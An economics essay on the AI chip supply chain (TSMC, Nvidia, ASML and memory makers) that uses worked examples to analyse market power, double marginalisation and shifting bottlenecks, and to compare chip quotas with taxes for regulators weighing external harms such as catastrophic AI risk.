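Even so, Wei couldn't say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

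TSMC is investing roughly in line with its sales, near the low end of its usual range, even though it expects the current shortage to get worse. Its capital spending in 2025 was $40.9 billion, or 34 per cent of its $122 billion revenue. The share was about 33 per cent in 2024 and should be about 35 per cent in 2026. ICLE puts the usual range since 2009 at 30 to 50 per cent, with a peak of 52.5 per cent in 2021. In October TSMC raised its forecast for sales growth in 2026 to 44 per cent but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

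TSMC has a reasonable explanation for not building all the capacity its customers ask for. If five AI companies each expect to win most of the market, their orders add up to more chips than the market will need. Wei told investors in July that every customer tried to tell the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC discounts customers' forecasts and sends its own staff to check that data centres are being built. It also takes competitors into account when it plans capacity.

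### Prices below what buyers would pay

TSMC seems to charge less than it could. Asked in July why its margin was lower than the memory makers', Wei said customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed. The finance chief, Wendell Huang, had earlier described the company's pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". He said price rises over the past few years had only just covered the rising cost of equipment, materials and labour.

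A low price can create a queue even when the seller doesn't cut output. If the single firm with capacity for 55 chips charged 60 above running cost in a boom instead of 95, buyers would want 90 chips, 35 more than it could make. The firm would make 55 chips at either price. It might still choose the lower price, because buyers who feel fairly treated are less likely to finance a rival.

TSMC's restraint on prices may be weakening. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources thought the company asserted its bargaining power more explicitly in its October earnings call. TSMC expects its gross margin to rise in the long run, although it slipped to 66.4 per cent in the third quarter.

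TSMC's profit goals are better evidence of market power than the shortage. In January the company said it could earn a gross margin of at least 56 per cent and a return on equity in the high twenties "through the cycle" (on average across booms and slumps). Return on equity is annual profit as a percentage of the money shareholders have in the business, and TSMC's was 35.4 per cent in 2025. In the example, competing firms on average earn just enough to cover the cost of their capacity, including a normal return for investors. A long-run return in the high twenties is probably well above normal, even for a risky business.

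Huang attributed much of TSMC's profitability to keeping its plants busy, which he explained by strong demand and disciplined capacity planning. This is consistent with TSMC building less capacity than competing firms would. But competing firms also try to avoid empty plants, and in the example they use the same share of their capacity as the single firm does.

### Do large chip firms profit from shortages?

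*No Shortage of Profit* (Mouré, 2022) argues that large chip firms deliberately limit production and do best when chips are scarce. ICLE, by contrast, argues that the industry's high profits reward firms for taking very large risks.

Mouré compared the ten largest US-listed chip manufacturers with the 500 largest companies in a database of North American firms, and measured success by how far the chip firms' return on equity exceeded the average of the 500. Mouré counted a year as a shortage year if news headlines reported a chip shortage.

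From 1980 to 2021, the chip firms beat the average by 46 per cent in shortage years and only just matched it in other years. There were shortages in 61 per cent of the years when they beat the average and in 28 per cent of the years when they trailed it. All but one of the periods in which they trailed the average were followed by a reported shortage the next year.

Mouré also found that prices across American chipmaking fell more slowly when output grew more slowly (a correlation of −0.91). Among the ten large firms, relative profitability tended to rise when the growth of capital spending slowed (−0.82). Mouré infers that the firms limit investment to raise prices, and suggests that talk of a shortage helps them justify the increases.

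The same patterns could appear without any market power. In the uncertain market above, competing firms earn 2,200 in a boom, when every line is full, and lose 2,200 in a slump. Firms tend to cut investment after a bad year, so they have too few plants when demand recovers. Profits then jump soon after investment has been low and fall again once new plants open. That cycle could produce Mouré's correlation of −0.82 and explain why shortages usually follow weak years.

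The −0.91 figure is even weaker evidence. Statisticians estimate the volume of chips by dividing the value of production by a price index. If the index overstates a price rise, the estimate understates output, so price and output appear to move in opposite directions. Even without such errors, customers buy more when prices fall, whether or not the sellers have market power.

Mouré shows that large chip firms have tended to do well during shortages, so they have little reason to fear them. But most shortages come with high demand, and a quota would reduce supply without increasing demand. We therefore can't infer from these figures whether a quota would raise profits.

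ICLE's argument starts with the risk of falling behind. Every few years, chipmakers have to spend tens of billions of dollars on a new generation of manufacturing before they know whether it will work or who will buy it. Intel lost its long-held technical lead by 2020 after serious trouble with its 10-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries gave up on the most advanced chips in 2018, and around a dozen Chinese projects spent an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without earning any revenue. TSMC took a large risk on Apple after 2010, when it had to borrow $7 billion and invest $9 billion even though it had agreed to make only half of the chips Apple wanted.

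The winner's profit in such a contest overstates how profitable it is to take part. Suppose three firms each spend 100 on a new process and only one succeeds. The three break even as a group if the winner earns 300, but that looks like a profit of 200 to anyone who ignores the losers. This is a good reason not to treat TSMC's margin as pure gain from market power. ICLE adds that a firm can earn such profits while producing at full capacity, and that it has to spend much of them on the next contest.

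The white paper is partly advocacy, since it warns governments against intervening in the industry. It is unclear whether any chip company helped pay for it. Its claim that every new generation reopens competition looks optimistic about the chances of TSMC's rivals. TSMC's share of the foundry market reached a record in 2026, and Wei said in January that almost all innovators were working with the company on its 2-nanometre process.

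ICLE's account of profits could be right even if TSMC underbuilds. Suppose the single firm in the uncertain market has to spend 1,825 a year on research to keep its lead, which is what it earns on average. It makes no excess profit, but it still builds capacity for only 55 chips, while competing firms would build capacity for 110.

Research costs would also give such a firm more reason to fight a cap. A cap of 40 chips would lower its average profit by 113 if it knew about the cap before building, and by 413 if it had already paid for the capacity to make 55. In either case, the firm could no longer cover its research costs.

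## Several dominant firms in one supply chain

ASML sells machines to TSMC, and TSMC makes chips for Nvidia. When one dominant firm sells to another, they can produce even fewer chips than a single firm doing the work of both would. In that case, a cap on output lowers both firms' profits.

### Two margins on one chip

In this version of the running example, two firms replace the single seller. A supplier makes each chip for 20 and sells it to a designer, which resells it and has no other costs. The supplier sets a price per chip, w, and the designer decides how many to order.

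The designer treats w as its cost, so it orders (120 − w)/2 chips, the point at which one more would bring in less than w. The supplier's profit is therefore

(w − 20) × (120 − w)/2,

which is largest at w = 70. The designer orders 25 chips and sells them at 95. The supplier earns 1,250 and the designer 625, or 1,875 together. A merged firm would make 50 chips, charge 70 and earn 2,500, so final buyers would gain from the merger too.

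Economists call this double marginalisation, because two firms each add a margin to the same chip. Akimitsu credits the result to Joseph Spengler, who published it in 1950. A 26th chip would cost the designer 70 and add only 69 to its revenue, so it doesn't order the chip, even though the supplier would earn 50 on it. Because the designer ignores the benefit to its supplier, it orders fewer chips than would maximise their joint profit, whereas Cournot rivals make more than would maximise theirs.

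This happens only if both firms have market power. If many designers competed, they would resell each chip for the 70 they paid for it, and the supplier would sell 50 chips.

A cap of 20 moves the two firms further from their joint-profit maximum. The designer would pay up to 80 per chip for 20 chips, so the supplier raises its price to 80.

| Cap | Supplier's price | Final price | Supplier's profit | Designer's profit |
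|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (25 chips made) | 70 | 95 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 800 | 100 |

If a cap cuts output by a fraction x, the supplier loses a fraction x² of its profit, as a single seller would, while the designer's profit falls to (1 − x)² of its previous level. Cutting output by a tenth costs the supplier 1 per cent of its profit and the designer 19 per cent. If TSMC set its prices this way, Nvidia would have much more reason than TSMC to fight a mild cap.

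If a third dominant firm, a machine maker, sits at the top of the chain and bears the whole cost of 20, output falls further, to 12.5 chips, and combined profit falls to 1,094.

### Contracts for quantity as well as price

The two firms lose 625 through their pricing, so they have good reason to write a better contract. The designer could pay the supplier a lump sum of 2,560 for 50 chips. The designer would sell them for 3,500 and keep 940, and the supplier would earn 1,560 after costs. Any sum between 2,250 and 2,875 would leave both better off than before. The sum they agree on depends on how well each could do without the other.

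Nvidia's agreements with its suppliers look more like this than like a posted price per chip. According to its published schedule, Nvidia had $279 billion in supply commitments in July 2026, of which $267 billion was due by January 2029. Most of the money is for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*, reported that SK hynix is also developing future memory jointly with Nvidia. In November Kress said that the supply agreements ran to the end of the decade (Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*), though only $12 billion of the commitments in the July schedule was due after January 2029.

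The memory contracts may fix volumes without fixing prices. Samsung and SK hynix have replaced one-year contracts with three- to five-year ones but expected to settle 2027 prices only at the end of 2026, according to Hardware Compass' *Többéves memóriaszerződéseket kötött az NVIDIA* (2026), a short article that draws on an analyst's report. The source is weak, but such terms would explain how Nvidia could commit to so much memory and still be surprised by its cost. They would also remove much of the double marginalisation, since a price agreed after the volume only divides the profit. Some would remain if the buyer ordered less because it feared a high price.

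When Nvidia pays for a supplier's expansion, it also reserves the new capacity. In October 2026 it announced such deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, for capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The size of its prepayments is unclear. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) puts inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments at $145 billion combined. But inventory of $25.8 billion and commitments of $119 billion add up to almost $145 billion, so either the prepayments were small or the commitments included them.

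The best public evidence on TSMC concerns volumes. Nvidia booked more than half of TSMC's 2026 output of CoWoS, the packaging that nearly all leading accelerators use, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the American think tank IFP. TSMC reportedly couldn't supply all the packaging Google asked for. A contract that eliminates double marginalisation can therefore also leave a rival of the buyer short of supply. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* warns competition authorities about exclusive agreements of this sort, but notes that no authority has completed a case on the AI supply chain.

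A quota costs firms more when they have good contracts with each other. Two firms that have agreed on 50 chips lose 100 in combined profit from a cap of 40. If they made only 25, that cap wouldn't affect them. A cap of 20 costs them 900 if they have agreed on 50 chips, and 275 if they make only 25.

Most of that loss could fall on the buyer. If the government imposed a cap of 20 after the designer had promised to pay 2,560 for 50 chips, the designer would take in 2,000 and lose 560. The supplier would make only 20 chips but still collect the full 2,560, so it would earn 2,160, more than it expected. Real contracts may excuse a buyer from paying when a new law stops it from using the goods. Unless Nvidia's contracts do this, Nvidia has strong reason to oppose a sudden quota and somewhat less reason to oppose one announced several years ahead.

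### Why ASML doesn't take most of the profit

In the three-firm example, the machine maker earns 625 of the 1,094 in total profit, or 57 per cent. ASML's share must be far smaller. TSMC's whole capital budget for 2026, which pays for buildings and for machines from every supplier, is at most $64 billion, while Nvidia made a gross profit of $86.7 billion in one quarter.

Akimitsu argues that the danger of a bottleneck like ASML is losing the input altogether, because a higher price for it would barely change the cost of the final product. If machines account for 2 of a chip's cost of 20, doubling their price raises the cost to 22 and cuts a single seller's output from 50 chips to 49. The argument holds for a modest price rise, but it makes it more puzzling that ASML doesn't charge more. If doubling its price would barely reduce its sales, a monopolist should want to do so more than once.

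ASML's contracts with TSMC are private, so the reasons are partly guesswork. ASML has few customers for its most advanced machines, and it needs them to adopt each new generation. These customers can also delay an order and run their old machines for longer, which a chip designer that has run out of wafers can't do.

A quota could hurt ASML more than its customers in percentage terms, because they buy many of its machines to expand. A foundry with 100 machines that each last ten years replaces about 10 a year. If it is growing by 20 per cent a year, it also buys about 20 to expand. A quota that froze its output would cut its purchases from 30 machines a year to 10, so the machine maker's sales would fall by two-thirds while the foundry's stayed level. The actual fall would be smaller, since phones and laptops also need advanced chips.

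### The bottleneck moves

Scarcity rent, the extra income from selling something in limited supply, tends to go to the stage that is hardest to expand. Suppose a chip costs 20 to make, with 8 going to the wafer, 8 to memory and 4 to packaging. Packaging can handle 30 chips, and every other stage can handle 60. The 30 chips sell for 90 each. If the other stages sell at cost, the packaging firm can charge 74 per chip for work that costs it 4, which gives it a rent of 70 per chip, or 2,100 in total.

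If packaging capacity then doubles to 60 while memory capacity drops to 40, the chips sell at 80. Memory makers can charge 68 for memory that costs them 8, and they collect a rent of 2,400. The packaging firm's price returns to 4, although its service is as essential as before.

Something like this has happened since 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of AI chips on CoWoS packaging capacity. Memory makers were then in a slump and cutting production. By late 2025 all three inputs were short, according to IFP. Packaging was sold out into 2026, customers wanted about three times as many 3-nanometre wafers as TSMC could make, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for memory. Nvidia reportedly dropped its plans for new gaming GPUs in 2026 and was expected to make fewer of some existing ones, to save memory for accelerators.

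Memory prices rose the most in 2026. But when an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the constraints, he declined and said the entire supply chain was "challenged" (Nvidia). He also said that land, power and buildings for data centres often have to be arranged two or three years ahead, so the next bottleneck may be outside the chip industry.

A firm that controls a bottleneck doesn't necessarily capture the extra profit that scarcity creates. Some customers reportedly offered TSMC double the normal price for wafers, yet TSMC has raised its prices much less than the memory makers have. Nvidia and the cloud companies keep the money TSMC could have charged. When two inputs are equally scarce, their suppliers' shares of the profit depend on bargaining.

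A quota on finished accelerators would add another bottleneck, the legal right to sell them. If the law allowed 30 chips when there was memory for 40, memory would no longer be scarce, and the rent of 2,100 would go to whoever held the right. Three memory makers would probably keep some of their margin, and they could sell part of their output to other customers. Still, the firms that profited most from the 2026 shortage could lose heavily if the government gave the rights to designers.

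### Did memory costs lower Nvidia's margin?

Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027, and blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* gives the same reason, but it is a commentary on Nvidia's forecast and so is hardly independent confirmation.

The explanation is consistent with a rough calculation. Blackwood reports that Nvidia later forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter. At October's margin of 74.8 per cent, the goods sold would cost Nvidia $32.8 billion. At 71.5 per cent, they would cost $37.1 billion, or 13 per cent more. If memory made up a third of Nvidia's costs, a 39 per cent rise in memory prices would account for the increase. Ordinary DRAM prices have risen far more than that, though HBM prices under long contracts may not have.

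If the single seller's cost rises by 13 per cent, from 20 to 22.6, its margin drops from 71.4 to 67.7 per cent while its price stays at 70, then recovers to 68.3 per cent once it raises the price to its new optimum of 71.3. This timing also fits Nvidia, which expected its margin to recover only partially after its own price increases.

Memory may not be the only cause. Nvidia was launching Vera Rubin at the same time, and Blackwood notes that complete racks combine parts with different cost structures. The October margin was almost a percentage point above Nvidia's forecast, so the squeeze was either milder or later than expected. In any case, the extra $4.3 billion is less than 5 per cent of the gross profit Nvidia would otherwise make in the quarter. Memory makers took a larger share of the rent from AI chips, but Nvidia kept most of its own.

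### Owners of chips already installed

Companies that already own accelerators can gain from scarcity without making any chips. The median price of renting an H200, a Hopper chip released in 2024, rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, according to IFP, although rents normally fall as chips age. In February 2026, Nvidia's executives said that much of even its six-year-old Ampere hardware was sold out in the cloud. The costly Hopper renewals reported that November suggest rents stayed high.

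An H200 rented around the clock at $4.00 an hour brings in about $35,000 a year, $7,000 more than at the earlier price. A new one cost roughly $27,000 to $34,000. The owner also pays for electricity, a building and staff. Large customers on long contracts usually pay less than the on-demand rate.

Yet recorded sales of Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. If the chips themselves had been scarce, that stock would have sold quickly. More likely, cloud companies were short of buildings with enough power and preferred to fill the ones they had with newer chips. The rents are good evidence that owners of working data centres gain from a shortage of computing power, but weaker evidence about a shortage of chips alone.

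A quota on new chips would make old ones more valuable. Suppose cloud companies already own 40 chips that are as good as new, and the price is 120 minus the total number of old and new chips. Without a quota, a single seller would make 30 more chips and sell them at 50 each, for a profit of 900. A cap of 10 raises the price to 70 and cuts the seller's profit to 500, a loss of 400. The 40 installed chips gain 20 each, or 800 in total, at the expense of the AI companies that rent them. Cloud companies might therefore support a quota that chipmakers opposed, at least until their chips wore out. Those that had rented out their chips at fixed prices wouldn't benefit until the contracts ended.

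Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds would give it a small share of what chip owners gain from a cap. In the example, the seller would break even if it received half of that gain. Nvidia receives only part of the rental income that some of its smaller customers earn, so the deals would offset little of what it lost on new chips.

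## How a regulator's preferred output compares with the producers'

A regulator deciding how many AI chips to allow has to compare what one more chip is worth to its buyer with the cost of making it plus the external harm it causes. External harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell the chip, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with AI. Producers lose no money from this harm, and a regulator isn't trying to maximise their profits, so the two will want the same output only by coincidence.

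Call the external harm h per chip, and keep the market as before (P = 120 − Q, with a cost of 20 per chip). A chip is worth making as long as someone would pay more for it than its production cost plus the harm it does. The regulator's preferred output is the point where the two are equal:

120 − Q = 20 + h, so Q = 100 − h.

The regulator wants 100 chips if they do no external harm, which is as many as competing chipmakers would sell. It wants none if each chip does external harm of 100 or more.

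### When a single seller makes the right number

A single seller makes 50 chips whatever the harm, h. If h is 20, the regulator wants 80 chips, 30 more than the seller makes. If h is 50, the regulator also wants 50 chips, and if h is 80, it wants only 20.

The regulator's preferred output matches the seller's only when the external harm from another chip equals the seller's markup, the gap between price and marginal cost. Suppose the seller stops at a point where the next buyer would still pay about 50 more than the chip costs to make. The regulator would stop there too only if that chip would do about 50 of harm to other people. This rule holds whatever the shape of demand.

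Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, gives a similar example about beer, which he says is rigged to make the monopolist's output match the right level. He adds that if a monopolist makes too little, a government can move output towards the right level by allowing some competition. But if a monopolist makes too much, more market power won't help, and the government needs a tax or a limit on quantity.

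Society loses d²/2 when output is d chips above or below the regulator's preferred level, so an error of 30 chips in either direction loses 450. Large errors matter far more than small ones. Suppose h is 50 and competing firms make 100 chips. Cutting output to 90 gains society 450, while the final cut from 60 to 50 gains only 50. A regulator with a rough estimate of h could therefore get most of the benefit, as long as it didn't cut output far too much.

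Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent. If that were its true markup, a regulator would want fewer of its chips only if each did harm worth more than three-quarters of its price. TSMC and the memory makers also charge well above their costs, which raises the threshold. In the earlier example of a dominant supplier selling to a dominant designer, the two firms made 25 chips and sold them at 95, so a regulator would want fewer only if h, the harm per chip, were above 75. But when existing factories are full, an extra chip may require a new one. Its true cost is then higher than the cost shown in the accounts, and the threshold is lower.

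### Three rivals and an accidental overlap

Three Cournot competitors make 75 chips, so a quota at the regulator's preferred output changes what they do only if h is above 25. The price is then 20 + h, which means the producers earn exactly h on each chip:

total profit = h × (100 − h).

| External harm per chip | Regulator's preferred output | Single seller's profit under the quota | Three rivals' total profit under the quota |
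|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 2,500 (no effect) | 1,875 (no effect) |
| 40 | 60 | 2,500 (no effect) | 2,400 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 (no effect) | 2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The quota raises the three rivals' profit if h is between 25 and 75 and lowers it if h is above 75. It can never raise the single seller's profit. With n equal sellers, the quota raises profit if h is between 100/(n + 1) and 100n/(n + 1), so for ten sellers the range is roughly 9 to 91.

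Even inside that range, the producers and the regulator agree only that output should fall. The producers want 50 chips whatever the harm, while the regulator would set a quota of 70 if h is 30 and a quota of 30 if h is 70. Either of the regulator's quotas would raise the producers' profit by 225, but a quota of 50 would raise it by 625. The producers therefore have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI if h is 30 and to play them down if h is 70. Their support for a quota is very weak evidence of whether the regulator has estimated the harm correctly.

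The overlap also depends on the cap raising the price. In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, banana plantations pollute the water that fishermen depend on. Capping banana output at the efficient 38,000 tons, down from 80,000, lowers the plantations' profits. They sell at a fixed price, so they lose sales without getting a higher price for the bananas they still sell. If a country capped the output of a small chipmaker competing in a world market, the chipmaker's profits would fall in much the same way.

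### Why a full tax can be wrong for a monopolist

A tax of h per chip, known as a Pigouvian tax, leads competing chipmakers to make 100 − h, the output the regulator wants. In 1969 James Buchanan argued that the same tax on a monopolist can make society worse off, because a monopolist already makes less than competing firms would.

In the example, a single seller facing a tax of t makes (100 − t)/2 chips. If h is 50, the seller is already making the right number, and a tax of 50 would cut its output to 25 and cost society 312.5. A tax equal to h benefits society on balance only if h is above about 67. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* credits Asch and Seneca with the general point that the outcome depends on the size of the harm relative to the monopolist's markup.

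A smaller tax can do better. R. David Simpson, in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* (1995), gives the formula that Barnett derived in 1980. When harm rises in step with output, it reduces to

best tax = h − (P − MC),

where MC, the seller's marginal cost, includes the tax. In the example, this comes to 2h − 100. If h is 80, the best tax is 60, which leads the seller to make 20 chips. If h is 20, the best "tax" is a subsidy of 60 per chip, which few governments would want to pay to a monopolist. If a seller could reduce the harm without making fewer chips, perhaps by vetting its customers, Barnett's full formula would put the tax closer to h.

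Buchanan's warning matters less when there are more sellers. With three rivals, the full tax helps if h is above 40. Goel and Hsieh (1997) similarly found in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* that Pigouvian taxes may still be useful under monopoly when the distortion from market power is small.

Simpson shows that the best tax can exceed the harm when rivals have different costs. Suppose one firm makes harmless chips at a cost of 10 each and sells 50, while another makes harmful chips at a cost of 50 each and sells 10, both at a price of 60. A small tax on the harmful chips makes the second firm cut its output by about twice as much as the first firm expands. Society loses about 20 when the second firm makes two fewer chips, but gains about 50 when the first firm makes one more. The tax is therefore worthwhile even before counting the harm it prevents.

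The first firm would also profit from this tax and might lobby for it. In Simpson's model, at most one of the two firms can gain from a higher tax, and that firm will usually want a higher tax than is good for buyers and producers as a whole, leaving harm aside. Simpson thinks the model is too simple to guide policy directly. He suggests that a tax equal to the harm may still be the best practical rule, since different assumptions push the best tax above or below the harm.

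A quota avoids the problem Buchanan identified with taxing a single seller. If the regulator sets the quota at 100 − h and the seller would produce less than that anyway, the quota has no effect, whereas a tax would cut output further.

### The monopolist as the conservationist's friend

Economists usually credit Robert Solow with the remark that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend. In *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish text of a lecture on minerals and oil, Solow (1974) observed that a monopolist will generally exhaust a mine more slowly than competing owners would, so someone who wants the mineral to last longer should welcome the monopolist.

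The remark does not always hold for oil. *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (Stiglitz, 1976) shows that if extraction costs nothing and the elasticity of demand is constant, a monopolist and a competitive industry use up the oil at the same rate. Both eventually sell the whole stock, so the monopolist can gain only by changing when it sells. Competing owners sell at a pace that makes the price rise at the rate of interest. A monopolist sells at a pace that makes its marginal revenue rise at that rate. With constant elasticity, marginal revenue is a fixed share of the price, so the monopolist's price also rises at the rate of interest. The monopolist does conserve more if extraction is costly or if demand becomes more elastic over time.

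Solow's remark fits chips better than oil, because a chipmaker that makes fewer chips this year isn't saving them to sell later. But a monopolist is a poor substitute for a regulator, because it makes 50 chips even when h is 80 and makes more whenever demand grows.

A monopolist may also find ways to sell more without lowering its price for everyone. Hemel lists this among eight objections to using market power to restrain harmful products. If the single seller in the example could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, it would sell 100 chips, earn 5,000 and no longer restrict supply at all. Nvidia's financing for selected customers is a small step in this direction. Hemel also warns that a monopolist may use its high profits to develop new harmful products and to lobby against a future tax. When h is 50, a monopolist keeps as profit the 2,500 that the government would raise from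 a Pigouvian tax on competing firms.

Hemel nevertheless tentatively concludes that competition authorities should sometimes allow mergers between makers of harmful products when a tax is politically impossible. Buchanan made a similar argument about organised crime in 1973, reasoning that a cartel might supply less crime than competing criminals would.

### How much harm does a chip do?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of h, and people disagree about whether it is even positive. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about whose gains and losses to count.

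The harm from energy use is the easiest to estimate. An accelerator that draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the server and cooling, uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If generating each kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $200 of damage, the harm is about $1,050 a year, or $5,300 over five years. An H200 recently sold for roughly $27,000 to $34,000. At Nvidia's company-wide margin, the markup would be $20,000 to $25,000, so energy use alone probably wouldn't justify making fewer chips than a monopolist does.

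Estimates of catastrophic risk vary much more. If a million extra accelerators raised the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $10,000 per chip, less than the markup. If they raised it by one in 1,000, the expected harm would be $100,000 per chip, several times the markup. Two careful people could easily differ by a factor of ten on such a small probability, which would lead one to want more chips than a monopolist makes and the other to want almost none.

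Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models may have dangerous capabilities even when trained with little computing power. If a developer can build such a model with chips that already exist, making one fewer chip does little to prevent the harm. They also list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. A quota could cause this harm if it left a few companies with most of the world's chips.

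External benefits can make h negative. A laboratory that uses AI to find a new drug earns something from it, but other researchers may learn from the discovery without paying. Only such spillovers count towards h, since the price already reflects the laboratory's own gain. Wider access is harder to classify. Cheaper chips might let a university or a small hospital use AI when it otherwise couldn't, and a government may value that use at more than the institution can afford to pay.

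Security can be a reason to restrict the supply of chips or to expand it. Sastry and colleagues note that governments restrict sales of compute to rival countries while investing in capacity at home and subsidising access for some users. In effect, these governments treat h as positive for chips that go to a rival and negative for some of those that stay.

### How different agencies would set h

A competition authority would probably set h at zero and want 100 chips. Hemel describes as dogma the view that such authorities should treat harmful products like any others. In 2016, the US Justice Department let the brewer A-B InBev buy SABMiller only if it gave up SABMiller's American business. The department wanted to keep beer prices down, despite the well-known harm alcohol does.

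An industrial ministry that valued innovation might set h at −10 and want 110 chips, which would sell for 10 each, half what they cost to make. But a ministry in Taiwan or South Korea might care more about its own companies' profits than about foreign buyers. If all the buyers were abroad and there were no external effects, it would want 50 chips, the same number a monopolist would choose.

A security agency would look at who gets the chips. Suppose a quarter of them reach a hostile country and cause harm of 160 each, while the rest cause none. The average harm is 40 per chip, so the best overall quota is 60 chips. An AI-safety regulator worried about catastrophe might set the harm per chip, h, at 80 and want output limited to 20 chips.

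| Agency | Illustrative h | Preferred output | Effect of that quota on a single seller's profit | Effect on three rivals' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial ministry | −10 | 110 | none | none |
| Competition authority | 0 | 100 | none | none |
| Security agency | 40 | 60 | none | +28% |
| AI-safety regulator | 80 | 20 | −36% | −15% |

With these invented values of h, three rival producers would gain from the security agency's quota and lose from the safety regulator's, so they would prefer the security agency to write the rules.

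### A monopoly in AI itself

Market power can slow the spread of AI even if chips are plentiful. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares an economy in which competing firms produce AI with one in which a monopolist does. The monopolist charges more, produces less AI and slows the transition to it.

In the model, labour produces AI, and AI is a perfect substitute for some workers, such as those who do routine coding. Other workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can either build AI or work elsewhere. A third group, such as nurses, doesn't build AI and can't be replaced by it, but benefits from using it. The firms that buy AI to make final goods compete with one another. The monopolist foresees how its decisions will change both wages and the price of AI.

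We can calculate the size of the slowdown in the simple case that Jackson and Kanik graph. Suppose AI has become four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using. The monopolist produces a little under half as much AI as competing firms would, and the economy's total output is about 5 per cent lower. The wages of workers whom AI can replace fall by 31 per cent from their level before AI, compared with 50 per cent under competition.

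Jackson and Kanik treat the lost output as a cost of monopoly because they are concerned with how to share the gains from AI among workers. A regulator with a high h might welcome the slowdown. But the model takes AI's productivity as given, so the slowdown is in the use of existing AI, not in progress towards more dangerous systems. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether a monopoly would speed up AI development. Large profits could pay for more research, so a monopolist might deploy AI slowly and still reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

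### Limiting the quantity or setting a price

A regulator that knew demand and costs exactly could reach the same output with a tax or a quota. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which works better when the regulator has to decide before it knows demand and costs. The regulator then can't be sure how many chips producers will make under a fixed tax per chip, or what the price will be under a fixed quota.

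Suppose chipmakers compete and h is 50, so the regulator can choose a tax of 50 or a quota of 50 chips. Buyers then turn out to value every chip at either 20 more or 20 less than expected, with equal probability. Under the tax, producers make 70 chips in the first case and 30 in the second, which is the right number each time. Under the quota, they make 50 chips in both cases, and society loses 200 each time.

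The quota does better if harm rises steeply with the number of chips. Suppose each chip beyond the 50th does s more harm than the one before it, and each chip below the 50th does s less harm than the one after it.

| s | Loss under the tax | Loss under the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 267 | 67 |

The two are equally good when s is 1, because the price also falls by 1 with each extra chip. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

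Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The formula applies to a cap if we treat the unmade chips as the product. C″ is then the rate at which the cost of giving up one more chip rises, B″ is the rate at which the benefit of giving it up changes, and σ² measures how uncertain the cost is. Here C″ is 1, B″ is −s and σ² is 400, so the tax's advantage is 200 × (1 − s). The formula is exact when both rates are constant and an approximation otherwise.

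Damage from energy use probably rises fairly steadily with the number of chips, which favours a tax. A quota works better if damage rises sharply at some threshold. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the AI equivalent might be the amount of computing power that makes a dangerous model possible. However, a regulator would need some idea of where the threshold is to set the quota below it.

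Uncertainty about the harm by itself favours neither the tax nor the quota, but it favours the quota if harm and demand rise together. They seem quite likely to do so for AI, since more capable systems would be more valuable to buyers and more dangerous. Suppose h is 70 when demand is high and 30 when it is low. The right output is then 50 chips in both cases, so the quota is exactly right, while the tax of 50 costs society 200 on average.

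Weitzman found that taxes gain an advantage over quotas when many producers have unrelated costs, because low-cost producers expand and high-cost ones cut back. The chip industry has few producers, and many of their costs move together because they depend on the same suppliers, so this advantage is probably small. When factories are running at full capacity, a moderate tax may not change output.

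Several governments may regulate chips separately. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that if their uncertainties are unrelated, each should still choose between a price and a quota by comparing the slopes of its own marginal costs and benefits. That condition would be hard to meet for AI, because a surprise jump in capabilities would affect every country at once.

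### Who uses the chips, and how fast they accumulate

Using a single value of h ignores large differences between users. In the security agency's example, a quota of 60 chips gives society a net benefit of only 1,800, because a quarter of the chips still reach the hostile country. If the government could block those sales completely and let everyone else buy at cost, they would buy 75 chips and the net benefit would be 3,750. Smuggling and rented computing power would reduce that gain, but blocking only half of the harmful sales could still usefully supplement an overall limit.

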